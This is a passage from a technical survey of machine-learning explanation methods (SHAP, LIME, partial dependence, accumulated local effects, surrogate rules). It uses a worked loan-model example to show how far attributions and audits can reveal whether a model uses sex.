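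Checking the inputs one at a time for correlation with sex can miss combinations that reveal it. For example, two yes-or-no inputs might be equal for every woman and different for every man, with each being "yes" for half of each group. Neither input alone is correlated with sex, but together they reveal it completely. An auditor can find such a combination by training a model to predict sex from all the inputs at once. To learn whether the lender's model uses the combination, the auditor must also check whether its scores differ between men and women.

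None of these tests shows whether a difference is justified. Part-time work may be a legitimate reason for a lower score if it affects repayment, but an auditor who knows the size of the gap still has to judge whether the effect on repayment is large enough to justify it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns more generally that explanations computed only from a model's outputs cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

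The explanations may also be less accurate for one group than for another. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied this for LIME in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, using simulated data and the 1994 census data. In the simulations, the gap in explanation quality between groups grew when the training data covered only part of the range of the disadvantaged group's features, when the features predicted the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the model lacked a feature that affects the outcome. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. The results on the census data confirmed the last two causes. An auditor who looks for proxies in LIME explanations should therefore measure how well the explanations match the model separately for men and women.

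## What happens to the output when a feature changes?

A lender's model may use income even if a higher income would not help a particular applicant. The applicant wants to know the direction of the effect, which is whether her score would go up or down if her income rose by a certain amount. Developers also ask about local sensitivity, which is whether the output changes at all when a feature varies within some range around a given input. If a classifier still labels a photograph "wolf" however the snow changes, it does not rely on the snow for that photograph.

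The sign of a SHAP value doesn't reliably show how the output would change if the feature changed, though people often read it that way. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes the convention that the absolute value indicates a feature's importance and the sign indicates the direction of its contribution to the prediction. In the loan model, a rural man's address has a SHAP value of −0.09, which compares him with the average applicant. Moving to a town would leave his score unchanged, because the model penalises only rural women.

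*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) distinguishes explaining one prediction against a background population from explaining a change between two inputs. To explain a change, its method divides the difference in output among the features that differ, using only the model's behaviour between the two inputs. If only one feature differs, that feature accounts for the whole difference in output.

### Attributions as evidence in a test

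*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022 preprint; PNAS, 2024) works out how much an attribution can reveal about such questions by treating them as hypothesis tests. One hypothesis might be that ten thousand euros more income would raise the applicant's score, and the other that it would lower it. The user has the attributions of all features for this applicant and chooses between the hypotheses by some rule, such as answering "raise" if income has a positive SHAP value. The rule may be as complicated as the user likes and may involve chance.

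In this test, sensitivity is the probability that the user answers "raise" when that answer is correct, and specificity is the probability that the user answers "lower" when that answer is correct. The user does not know which model produced the attributions, so each probability is the lowest one over all models for which that answer is correct. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raise" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. With guessing, the two always add up to 1, so a rule is better than guessing in the worst case only if its sum exceeds 1.

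The result covers every attribution method that satisfies two axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over a baseline distribution, or minus the output at a single reference input.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

For such a sum, the two axioms leave no freedom. The attribution of feature j must be

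φⱼ(x) = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]

where E is the average over the baseline. Marginal SHAP satisfies both axioms, as does Integrated Gradients, which uses the reference input instead of the average. Conditional SHAP can break the linearity axiom when features are correlated, as it did with sex and part-time work.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that no rule based on the attributions at the given input has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. First, the baseline must include values of the feature outside the range that the question is about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour inside that range does not determine its behaviour outside it, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

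### Three models with the same attribution

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions there. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand euros, and an applicant earns 50 thousand. For three models, the table gives the part of the score that depends on income, which is linear between the listed points.

| Income (thousands) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
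|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Between incomes of 40 and 60 thousand, each extra thousand raises the score by 0.03 in model A, lowers it by 0.03 in model B, and leaves it unchanged in model C. The average score over all incomes is 0.38 in each model. In model A, for example, incomes below 40 contribute 0.4 × 0.2, incomes from 40 to 60 contribute 0.2 × 0.5, and incomes above 60 contribute 0.4 × 0.5. The SHAP value of the applicant's income is therefore 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12 in all three models. Integrated Gradients with a reference income of 0 gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in all three.

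Attributions for other features do not help tell A, B and C apart. If all three models also contain the same terms for age, debts and a hundred other features, then by linearity those features have the same attributions in each model.

Suppose a user who receives these attributions answers "raise" with probability q. If the model is A, this answer is right, so the sensitivity is at most q. If the model is B, it is wrong, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. Sensitivity and specificity therefore sum to at most 1, whatever rule the user follows. The same comparison between A and C shows that the user cannot tell whether the score changes with income near 50 thousand.

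Other pairs of local behaviours work too. Inside the range, the function can take any shape that passes through 0.5 at 50 thousand. Completeness then constrains only the average, and raising or lowering the function somewhere outside the range can restore it. This step needs both assumptions. If the baseline had no incomes outside the range, changes there would not affect the average, and if the models were too rigid, those changes would be impossible.

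A neural network can also easily represent the models in the table. Model A is 0.2 + 0.03·max(0, x − 40) − 0.045·max(0, x − 60), which needs two rectified linear units, the most common building block of such networks.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions behind their attributions. A reader who knows the baseline knows what the 0.12 is relative to, but A, B and C have the same baseline, so the reader still can't tell which way the score would move if the feature changed.

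### Scope of the result, and a direct alternative

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce a pair like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran such tests on models for eight datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little or no better than guessing. This is evidence that the problem extends beyond constructed examples, though a rule that fails on these datasets might still work on a model with a simpler shape.

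If the user knows that the model is linear, the attribution shows whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, because dividing the SHAP value by the feature's difference from its mean gives the coefficient. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope near the applicant is the same as everywhere else.

The theorem does not count against plain gradients for very small changes either, because the gradient is not a complete attribution and its sign gives the right direction for a small enough step. How small the step must be depends on the model. In model A, an applicant with an income of 59 thousand scores 0.77, and the gradient is +0.03 per thousand. That gradient is correct for the next thousand, but the score starts to fall at an income of 60 thousand, so with ten thousand more she would score only 0.665.

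The result also applies only to attributions at one input. At an income of 60 thousand, the SHAP value of income is 0.42 in model A and −0.18 in model B, so a user with explanations for both incomes could distinguish these two models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. For a rise of ten thousand euros, one extra evaluation of each model is enough, and the results are 0.8 for model A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. A question about a whole range takes more evaluations, such as one for each thousand euros, and the score could still dip between two tested values. The computation needed for one set of exact SHAP values would be enough to answer many such questions directly.

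Evaluating the model directly takes a lot of computation when several features may change together, since ten values for each of six features make a million combinations. It also requires access to the model. A rejected applicant who receives only a list of SHAP values cannot run the model, and she cannot tell from the list whether a higher income would have helped her.

### Partial dependence and opposite effects

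Evaluating the model for one applicant at many incomes gives one of the individual curves that VINE sorts into groups, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Partial dependence is their average over n people:

PDⱼ(t) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(t, xᵢ without feature j)

Each term in the sum is the output for person i with feature j set to t. The plot shows how the mean score would change if everyone's income changed from one value to another, which is an average version of the applicant's question.

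If a feature has no interactions, the average change in output is also the change for each person, because the individual curves have the same shape and differ only in height. A partial dependence plot of income would therefore show the different shapes of models A, B and C, which a SHAP value at 50 thousand cannot distinguish. This does not contradict the theorem, because the plot uses outputs at many incomes.

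With interactions, effects can cancel. Suppose each unit of a feature adds a to the output for a share p of the population and b for everyone else. Then

PD(t) = constant + [p·a + (1 − p)·b]·t

and the curve is flat whenever p·a = −(1 − p)·b. This happens if half of the people gain 5 per unit and the other half lose 5. It also happens if 80% gain 0.01 and 20% lose 0.04, so a flat curve can conceal a strong effect on a minority.

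Goldstein and colleagues simulated the first case with 1,000 observations of the target

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and otherwise 0, and each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. They fitted boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve of X₂ suggested that it hardly mattered, while the individual curves fell into a rising group and a falling one. In real data on house prices in Boston, a random forest's partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was also nearly flat. The individual curves showed that the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms, and to fall elsewhere. The differences reached about 14% of the range of prices.

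A global curve can hide differences between a feature's individual effects, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) call aggregation bias in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days, and the global curve blends the two. Their method, GADGET, splits the data like a decision tree, choosing the splits that make the individual effects within each region as similar as possible, and then draws a curve for each region.

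GADGET also works with SHAP dependence plots, which plot each person's SHAP value for a feature against the value of that feature. By the theorem, the height of a single point does not reliably show the direction of the feature's effect, so the reader has to compare points that belong to different people. Interactions distort that comparison even when the points are coloured by the interacting feature. In the loan model, the SHAP value of address is +0.01 for urban men and −0.09 for rural men. A plot coloured by sex would suggest that a rural address lowers the model's output for a man by 0.10, when it has no effect on his output. For women, the plotted drop is 0.30 and the true drop is 0.40. The two plotted drops average 0.20, which is the correct average effect of a rural address, but neither is correct for its own group.

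SHAP also gives less weight to interactions that involve more features. Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a simulated target in which the effect of one feature depended on up to three others. With boosted trees, SHAP values computed once at the start led to the correct second level of splits in 10% of 30 runs. Recomputing the values after each split raised this to 87%, and partial dependence reached 90%.

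### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence sets a feature to the same value for every data point, including points whose other features never occur with that value. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows the error this can cause. Apley drew 200 points close to the line x₁ = x₂, set the target to x₁ + x₂², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The tree overestimated the target in a region with no data, where x₁ is small and x₂ is large. Partial dependence included that region in its average, so its curve for x₁ was much too high at small values.

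One alternative, the marginal plot, averages the output over only the people who have the value t. This avoids including people who could not exist, but it mixes the feature's effect with the effects of correlated features. In the lender's part-time example, a marginal plot would show women scoring 0.8 lower than men on average in a model that ignores sex.

Apley's method, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. One cuts the feature's range into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of people in each. For every person in an interval, one computes the output with the feature at the upper end minus the output with it at the lower end, keeping the person's other features. The mean of these differences is the local effect for the interval, and the curve adds up the local effects from left to right:

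ALEⱼ(t) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ without j) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ without j)] − constant

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains t. The inner sum runs over the nₖ people in interval k, which extends from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant gives the curve a mean of zero. Each person's feature value moves only to the ends of their own interval, so the inputs stay close to real ones. Because each difference is between two predictions for the same person, the influence of correlated features cancels.

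*DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) compares the three curves on a function of two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and range from 0 to 1. The output is 1 − x₁ − x₂ if the features add up to at most 1, and 0 otherwise. Raising x₁ alone should therefore lower the output at a steady rate until x₁ reaches 0.5 and have no effect after that.

| Method | Change as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.5 | Change as x₁ goes from 0.5 to 1 |
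|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Marginal plot | −1 | 0 |
| ALE | −0.5 | 0 |

The marginal plot shows twice the true effect because x₂ rises along with x₁. Partial dependence shows a decline in the upper half because it includes combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1. ALE can have a similar problem when its intervals are wide, so DALE uses the model's gradient at each real data point instead of moving points to the ends of an interval.

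ALE also needs fewer evaluations, two per person for each feature, while partial dependence needs one per person for every value on the grid. With 50 values, partial dependence needs 25 times as many. But ALE is more sensitive to the amount of data. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) found this in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* by comparing estimated curves with the true effects in simulated data. For boosted trees that overfitted 1,250 cases, the variance of one ALE curve was 0.10 when estimated on the training data and 0.53 when estimated on the 250 held-out cases. They had expected that using training data might bias the curves, but the bias was negligible, and they conclude that the larger sample is often the better choice.

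Herbinger and colleagues tested how correlation between features affects GADGET, using a target whose slope in X₁ is +3 when X₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. GADGET should therefore split the data on X₃ first. When X₁ and X₃ had a correlation of 0.9 and the model was a neural network, it did so in all 30 runs with ALE but in only 70% of runs with partial dependence.

ALE is also an average, so opposite effects cancel in it too. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the average slope at every value of X₂ is −5 + 10 · ½ = 0, so the ALE curve of the true function is flat. *RHALE* (2023) therefore measures how far the local effects spread around the average. In the simulation, half the slopes are −5 and half are +5, so their standard deviation is 5, which reveals the effect that the curve hides. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*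 (2026) uses a similar spread, computed from partial dependence by default, to find regions where a feature behaves differently. It argues that correlation may bias the individual effects, but that their spread will still be large where there are real interactions.

When features are both correlated and interacting, partial dependence and ALE curves can differ in direction. Apley's example is f = x₁·x₂ with two standard normal features whose correlation is ρ. The partial dependence curve of x₁ is flat at 0, while the ALE curve is ρ·(x₁² − 1)/2, which for positive ρ falls until x₁ = 0 and then rises. It has this shape because x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁, and raising x₁ lowers the output when x₂ is negative and raises it when x₂ is positive. Neither curve describes a person with x₂ = 1, whose output rises by 4 as x₁ goes from −2 to 2, since the ALE curve is equally high at both ends.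 Apley considers the choice between the two curves largely academic here, because a strong interaction makes it essential to plot the joint effect of both features.

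## How much a collection of local explanations pins down

An attribution at one input is consistent with many models, including models whose predictions move in opposite directions when income rises. A global explanation draws on local explanations at many inputs, each of which rules out some more models. How much this narrows the possibilities depends mostly on what one already knows about the model.

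Suppose someone knows that the lender's model has three yes-or-no features and how common each is among applicants, but doesn't know the formula. There are eight possible applicants, so the model amounts to eight unknown scores. A SHAP explanation of one applicant gives her score and three SHAP values, or four numbers in all. A second explanation adds only three, because subtracting the SHAP values from the score gives the average score, which is the same for everyone. Two explanations therefore give seven equations for eight unknowns, which isn't enough to determine the model.

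Three local explanations can be enough if they are for the right applicants. Explanations for a low-income urban man, a high-income urban man and a high-income rural woman determine all eight scores, including the 0.4 deduction for every rural woman. Explanations for a low-income urban man, a high-income urban woman and a high-income rural man do not, because some of their equations are redundant.

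A model with d yes-or-no features has 2^d scores, one for each possible input. Each explanation after the first adds at most d numbers, so determining every score takes at least (2^d − 1)/d explanations, which is 103 for ten features and about 36 million for thirty. But if we know that the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, a single explanation is enough for any number of features, because each SHAP value gives that feature's coefficient.

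### When one explanation is informative

Counting equations doesn't work for features like income, which can take any value. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers them too. It starts with the class of models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one applicant removes every model that predicts something else for her. Learning the explanation also removes every model that would have a different explanation at that input. The paper calls the explanation informative if this second step lowers the complexity of the class.

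Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of models can fit random noise. One draws n inputs from the population and labels each +1 or −1 by a coin toss. A model's agreement with these labels is the average of output times label. The Rademacher complexity is the highest agreement of any model in the class, averaged over many draws. If the class contains only one model, the complexity is 0, because that model's agreement with random labels averages to 0. If the class contains one model that always returns +1 and one that always returns −1, the complexity for two inputs is 0.5. The best agreement is then 1 when the two labels match, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the class can produce any pattern of labels, the complexity is 1.

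Almost every explanation excludes some models, so excluding a model is not enough to make an explanation informative. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at one applicant rules out only the trees that split exactly at one of her feature values. The remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set did, so the explanation is not informative.

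Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four types of explanation. They assume that the data has continuous features and, in most cases, that outputs lie between −1 and 1.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slope and limited curvature |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
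| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, some input with the other label | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, the closest input with the other label | – | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth |

The proof for gradients changes a model only inside a tiny ball around the applicant, too small to contain any of the n random inputs. The changed model matches the true one inside the ball, so it has the right gradient, but it can fit any labels outside the ball. Limiting the slope alone doesn't prevent this, because the slope could still change abruptly next to the applicant, but limiting how fast the slope changes does prevent it. Requiring the model to be simple on a large scale isn't enough either. If it can be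 any function within a small distance of a straight line, tiny steep wiggles can produce any gradient at a given point.

This result is less obvious for SHAP values than for gradients, because SHAP values depend on much more of the input space. An applicant's marginal SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with her. A deep enough tree can cut out thin slices around her exact income, age and other feature values, and copy the true model there. Outside the slices, it can give the n random inputs any labels, in regions so small that its average output can still match the true model's. The applicant's explanation is then correct but gives no information about other people's scores. The result also holds for sums of one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP recovers each term of such a sum at the given input.

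This proof requires that nobody else has exactly the same value of any feature. That is reasonable for precisely measured blood pressure, but not for yes-or-no features. In the loan data, every applicant shares at least one value with six of the seven other possible applicants, so an explanation of one applicant's score also constrains the scores of those six. Real data about people usually includes both kinds of feature.

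The last column of the table is weaker than it may seem, because any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small. If the function has no curvature, a gradient and a prediction determine it completely. The gradient is still informative under any finite limit on curvature, but the limit can be so high that the gradient has no practical use. The definition also does not identify what the recipient has learned.

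### Explanations that hold over a region

Two kinds of explanation in the table are informative for every class listed. An anchor without exceptions fixes the label throughout a region, and so does the closest counterfactual, because every input nearer than it must have the original label. But according to Günther and colleagues, practical software searches for a nearby input with the other label and can't guarantee that it is the closest.

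They show that a gradient becomes informative if the provider also guarantees a limit on how fast it changes within a stated radius of the applicant. This holds even if the model could be any differentiable function with limited slope, in which case the gradient alone is not informative.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, apply the same idea to counterfactuals and SHAP values. They prove that a counterfactual is informative if every input in some box around the suggested input gets the better outcome, or if the same change would also work for every input in some box around the original one. Otherwise it is uninformative.

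Their example is a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree refuses an applicant without savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, any larger amount also works, provided that she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. The card also states that the model refuses similar applicants for the same reason if they are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 marks. This last statement is already a small global explanation, since it covers a group defined by a rule.

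For SHAP, their example is a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. The card takes the box spanned by the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and plots their SHAP values for age with a fitted curve. It then varies the age of each patient in the box and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines. If the lines are close together, the curve approximates the effect of age in that region. In one example they are far apart, and the SHAP values for age rise while the patient's predicted risk falls. This happens because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features.

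For the loan model, changing a man to a woman changes the score by 0 in towns and by −0.4 in the countryside. A card covering all applicants would therefore show lines at 0 and −0.4, so the reader can see that the SHAP values for sex don't give the effect for any particular person. A card covering only rural applicants would have both lines at −0.4. Readers can use such cards to answer a question about direction, but the answer comes from evaluating the model directly, and the SHAP values add little to it. The provider needs full access to the model to make the cards, so an applicant has to trust the provider.

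### Checking explanations against decisions

People who don't trust the provider could pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, by Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg, works out how many cases they would need. It treats a local explanation as a region around an input together with a simple classifier that should agree with the model in that region. For an anchor, the region is a box and the classifier always gives the same label. For LIME or a gradient, the region is a small neighbourhood and the classifier is linear. SHAP does not specify a region, so the results don't cover it.

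The auditor receives n cases drawn at random from the population, with the model's decision and explanation for each. The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor has to estimate the explainability loss, the share of all cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to the average local loss because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

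Suppose the lender tells a rejected high-income rural woman that it refuses all high-income applicants with rural addresses. The explanation's region contains all such applicants, but the lender approves the men, who make up half of them, so the local loss is 0.5. A single approved man from this group disproves the explanation. These men make up 2.5% of applicants, so a random sample of 119 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

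But the women who receive the false explanation are also only 2.5% of applicants. If all other explanations are correct, the explainability loss is 0.025, so an auditor whose estimate may be off by 0.03 could report a loss of 0 and still meet the standard. Like an aggregate SHAP value, the loss is small when the affected group is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trusting explanations, since explanations that match the model can still mislead.

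The number of cases the auditor needs depends on what the paper calls locality. The locality λ is the smallest share of the population that falls in any explanation's region. If regions are small, few of the sampled cases land in them, and the auditor has nothing to compare an explanation with. The paper proves two bounds:

- For any auditor and almost any population, there are a model and a set of anchor-like explanations with locality λ for which the auditor fails at least a third of the time if n is below roughly 1/(ελ), up to a constant. Here ε is the larger of two tolerances, one for the estimate (ε₂) and one for the threshold γ (ε₁).
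- A simple auditor succeeds with high probability if n is about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²), up to logarithmic factors. It sets some cases aside and tests their explanations on the other cases that fall in their regions.

As the tolerances shrink, both bounds grow in proportion to 1/λ. The proof of the first bound must allow for an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions. It uses two kinds of model whose error rates vary from region to region. Both sets of rates have the same average, the same average square, and so on for many powers. An auditor who sees only a few cases from each region therefore gets the same evidence for both kinds of model, although their explainability losses differ.

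When there are many features, the region a local explanation covers can contain very little of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three closely nested spheres and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. The table gives the average number of random cases needed to get one in the largest region that avoids this error.

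| Number of features | Random cases per case in the region |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 19,683 |
| 20 | 1.2 billion |
| 30 | 69 trillion |

With 22 features, there are already more regions than people in the world, and one case per region is far too few to estimate a local loss. With γ = 0.1, tolerances of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the simple auditor needs about six million cases in each region.

The spheres are an artificial example, and the paper doesn't measure how local real explanations are. It argues from published pictures that explanations of image classifiers are specific to one image, so their regions must contain almost no other real images. Anchors can cover much larger regions in tables with few features. In the loan data, for example, the anchor "low income" covers half of all applicants.

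These bounds apply to auditors who can't choose their cases. An auditor who can, like the one in XAudit, could submit applications for two high-income rural applicants who differ only in sex and learn from the two decisions that the lender's explanation is false. The bounds thus limit how well outsiders can check explanations, but they don't make it hard to find out whether a model uses sex.

### The queries behind each explanation

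An explanation can also be wrong because it was computed from too few queries to the model. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a regression to the model's outputs on inputs with random features blanked out. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this procedure as communication over a noisy channel, where the message is the list of features that matter and each query carries a limited amount of information about it.

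If two of twelve features matter, there are 66 possible pairs, and identifying the right one takes log₂ 66 ≈ 6.0 bits. For two of a thousand features, it takes 18.9 bits. The capacity of the line is the most information one query can reveal on average. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if an explanation requires more bits per query than the capacity, the probability of error approaches 1 for any method as the number of queries grows and the required bits per query stay fixed. Below the capacity, an exhaustive search over sets of features succeeds with probability approaching 1.

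In a simulation with twelve features, two of which mattered, the exhaustive search became reliable close to the theoretical limit. A sparse regression like LIME's needed more queries, and an ordinary regression like KernelSHAP's needed the most. A second test divided a photograph of an astronaut into patches and used 300 queries to find the patches that affected a function of the brightness of the face. With few patches, the explanation picked out the face. Its correlation with the true answer dropped quickly as the number of patches passed about 150 and had collapsed by about 300. A finer heat map can therefore be less accurate if the number of queries stays the same.

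The theory assumes a linear response with random noise, whereas most trained models always return the same output for the same input. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the nonlinear part of the response as noise. When they simulated interactions between features directly, the error rate stopped falling even as the linear effects grew stronger. The photograph test also used a simple formula in place of a trained classifier. Exact SHAP values avoid the limit but require evaluating every set of features.

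The theorem covers one explanation at one input, and Karakaya and Ercetin do not extend it to averages over many. Some errors would cancel in an average, but the usual aggregate SHAP value takes absolute values first, which turns random errors into apparent importance. If an unused feature's estimated SHAP values have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.025, its aggregate value is about 0.02, the same as the true aggregate value of sex in the loan model. A non-zero aggregate therefore proves that a model uses a feature only if the SHAP values are exact.

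### From one explanation to many

A set of explanations can be informative even if each explanation in it is uninformative. Günther and colleagues state the opposite, and conclude that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. Suppose the model could be any deep tree. One explanation shows only that the tree is constant or uses income, and another shows only that it is constant or does not use income. Neither is informative alone, because trees that use income can fit random labels, and so can trees that don't. Together, the two explanations prove that the tree is constant, and a constant tree cannot fit random labels.

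For gradients and SHAP values, the proofs extend to any finite number of explanations. A function can match the true model in a tiny ball around each of a thousand applicants, and a tree can match it on thin slices around each of their feature values. Either can still fit any labels for everyone else. A summary contains no more information than the explanations behind it, so it can't narrow the class of possible models further, and it usually narrows it less. For example, a score that rises steadily with income and one that falls at the same rate have the same aggregate SHAP value, although their individual SHAP values differ.

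The positive results do not extend so easily. Günther and colleagues leave to future work how many explanations it takes to establish, for example, that a model uses a discriminating feature. Their theorems don't establish how far an aggregate SHAP value, a set of representative explanations or a clustering narrows down the possible models. The theorem that attributions can be no better than guessing likewise covers only one input.

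A collection that is uninformative in this sense can still be useful. Learning a deep tree's predictions for a thousand random people does not lower the complexity of the class either, since a deep tree can match those predictions and still predict anything for everyone else. Yet statisticians routinely estimate a model's accuracy from a thousand test cases. Rademacher complexity accounts for every model that fits the evidence, including those that behave unusually at exactly the sampled inputs. Such a coincidence is unlikely if the model is fixed before anyone draws the sample. A random sample of exact explanations therefore supports conclusions about averages over the population, but much weaker ones about small groups.

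The same reasoning explains why a SHAP value of zero at one input can prove little, while zeros on the whole extended support prove that the model ignores the feature. Each zero gives one equation that the model must satisfy. In the loan data, if the SHAP value of sex is zero for four men, one for each combination of income and address, the four equations together imply that sex never affects the score. If we know only three of these zeros, the model could still use sex.

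An auditor can't check every input when features are continuous, so they have to sample shuffled rows. Suppose a model has ten features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the auditor finds that one feature's exact SHAP value is zero in each of 30,000 such rows. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the feature's aggregate value on the extended distribution is below 0.0001. By the d²ε bound, some model without the feature has a mean squared difference from the original of less than 0.01. If the auditor instead redraws the feature in each of the 30,000 rows and the output never changes, the bound on the mean squared difference is 0.0001, a hundred times lower, and the test takes two evaluations per row.

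## Simple models and rule sets that imitate the original

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the original. It can be a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a few linear models, and it is fitted to the original's outputs for many inputs rather than to the true outcomes. Its fidelity is the rate at which it agrees with the original, which should be measured on inputs that were not used for fitting. A reader can see which features the surrogate uses, in which direction they affect its output, and at what values. But these are facts about the surrogate, and they apply to the original only where the two models agree.

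In the loan example, the rule "approve if income is high" agrees with the lender's model on 97.5% of applicants.

| Group | Share of applicants | Fidelity of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 97.5% |
| Men | 50% | 100% |
| Women | 50% | 95% |
| Rural women | 5% | 50% |
| High-income rural women | 2.5% | 0% |

The rule does not include sex, so a reader would conclude that the lender ignores it. The only applicants whom the lender rejects because of their sex are high-income rural women, and the rule is wrong for all of them. Adding an exception for rural women would make the rule exact, but a procedure that trades fidelity against length may leave the exception out because it raises fidelity by only 2.5 percentage points.

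High fidelity can also mean little if one output is much more common than the other. A rule that rejects everyone would agree with this lender's model on 52.5% of applicants. If the model approved only 2% of applicants, the same useless rule would have a fidelity of 98%.

### Merging local rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, build a surrogate by merging local explanations that have the form of rules, such as "if age is at least 25 and the applicant is unemployed, refuse". The method has five steps:

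1. Produce a local rule for each case in a sample. Setzu and colleagues used LORE, which fits a small decision tree to artificial cases near the real one. At first, each rule forms a set of its own.
2. Compare the sets in pairs by dividing the number of cases that both cover by the number that at least one covers. Take the most similar pair.
3. Merge the two sets, using a random batch of 128 cases to find rules that cover the same case. If the rules give the same outcome, join them. If they give different outcomes, cut one of them back.
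4. Keep the merged set if it does at least as well on a criterion that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. Otherwise try the next pair, and stop when no merge passes.
5. For each outcome, discard all but the rules with the highest fidelity.

To predict a new case, GLocalX uses the most accurate rule that covers it, or the most common outcome if no rule does.

Joining two rules widens the ranges of the features they share and drops every feature that appears in only one of them. Suppose the local rules for two of the lender's applicants are "approve if high income and urban" and "approve if high income and male", both of which are always right. Joining them drops address and sex and leaves "approve if high income", the rule with 97.5% fidelity. If the collection also contains a rule that rejects high-income rural women, the joined rule conflicts with it, but GLocalX detects the conflict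 only if the batch includes such a woman. About 4% of batches of 128 applicants include none. If only 1% of applicants were rural, 73% of batches would include none.

Cutting leaves the higher-fidelity rule unchanged and removes the shared range from the other rule, one feature at a time. Suppose the higher-fidelity rule refuses applicants aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000 euros, and the lower-fidelity rule accepts applicants aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, the lower-fidelity rule covers only applicants aged 20 to 24 who ask for more than 8,000 but less than 10,000. This removes more than the overlap, since only the lower-fidelity rule covered a 22-year-old who asks for 12,000, and now neither rule does.

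Setzu and colleagues compared GLocalX with decision trees fitted directly to the original model's outputs and with the full set of local rules. The table gives each method's fidelity on new cases, with the number of rules in brackets.

| Original model | GLocalX | Tree at most four levels deep | Full tree | All local rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, census income | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.917 (1,068) | 0.880 (6,838) |
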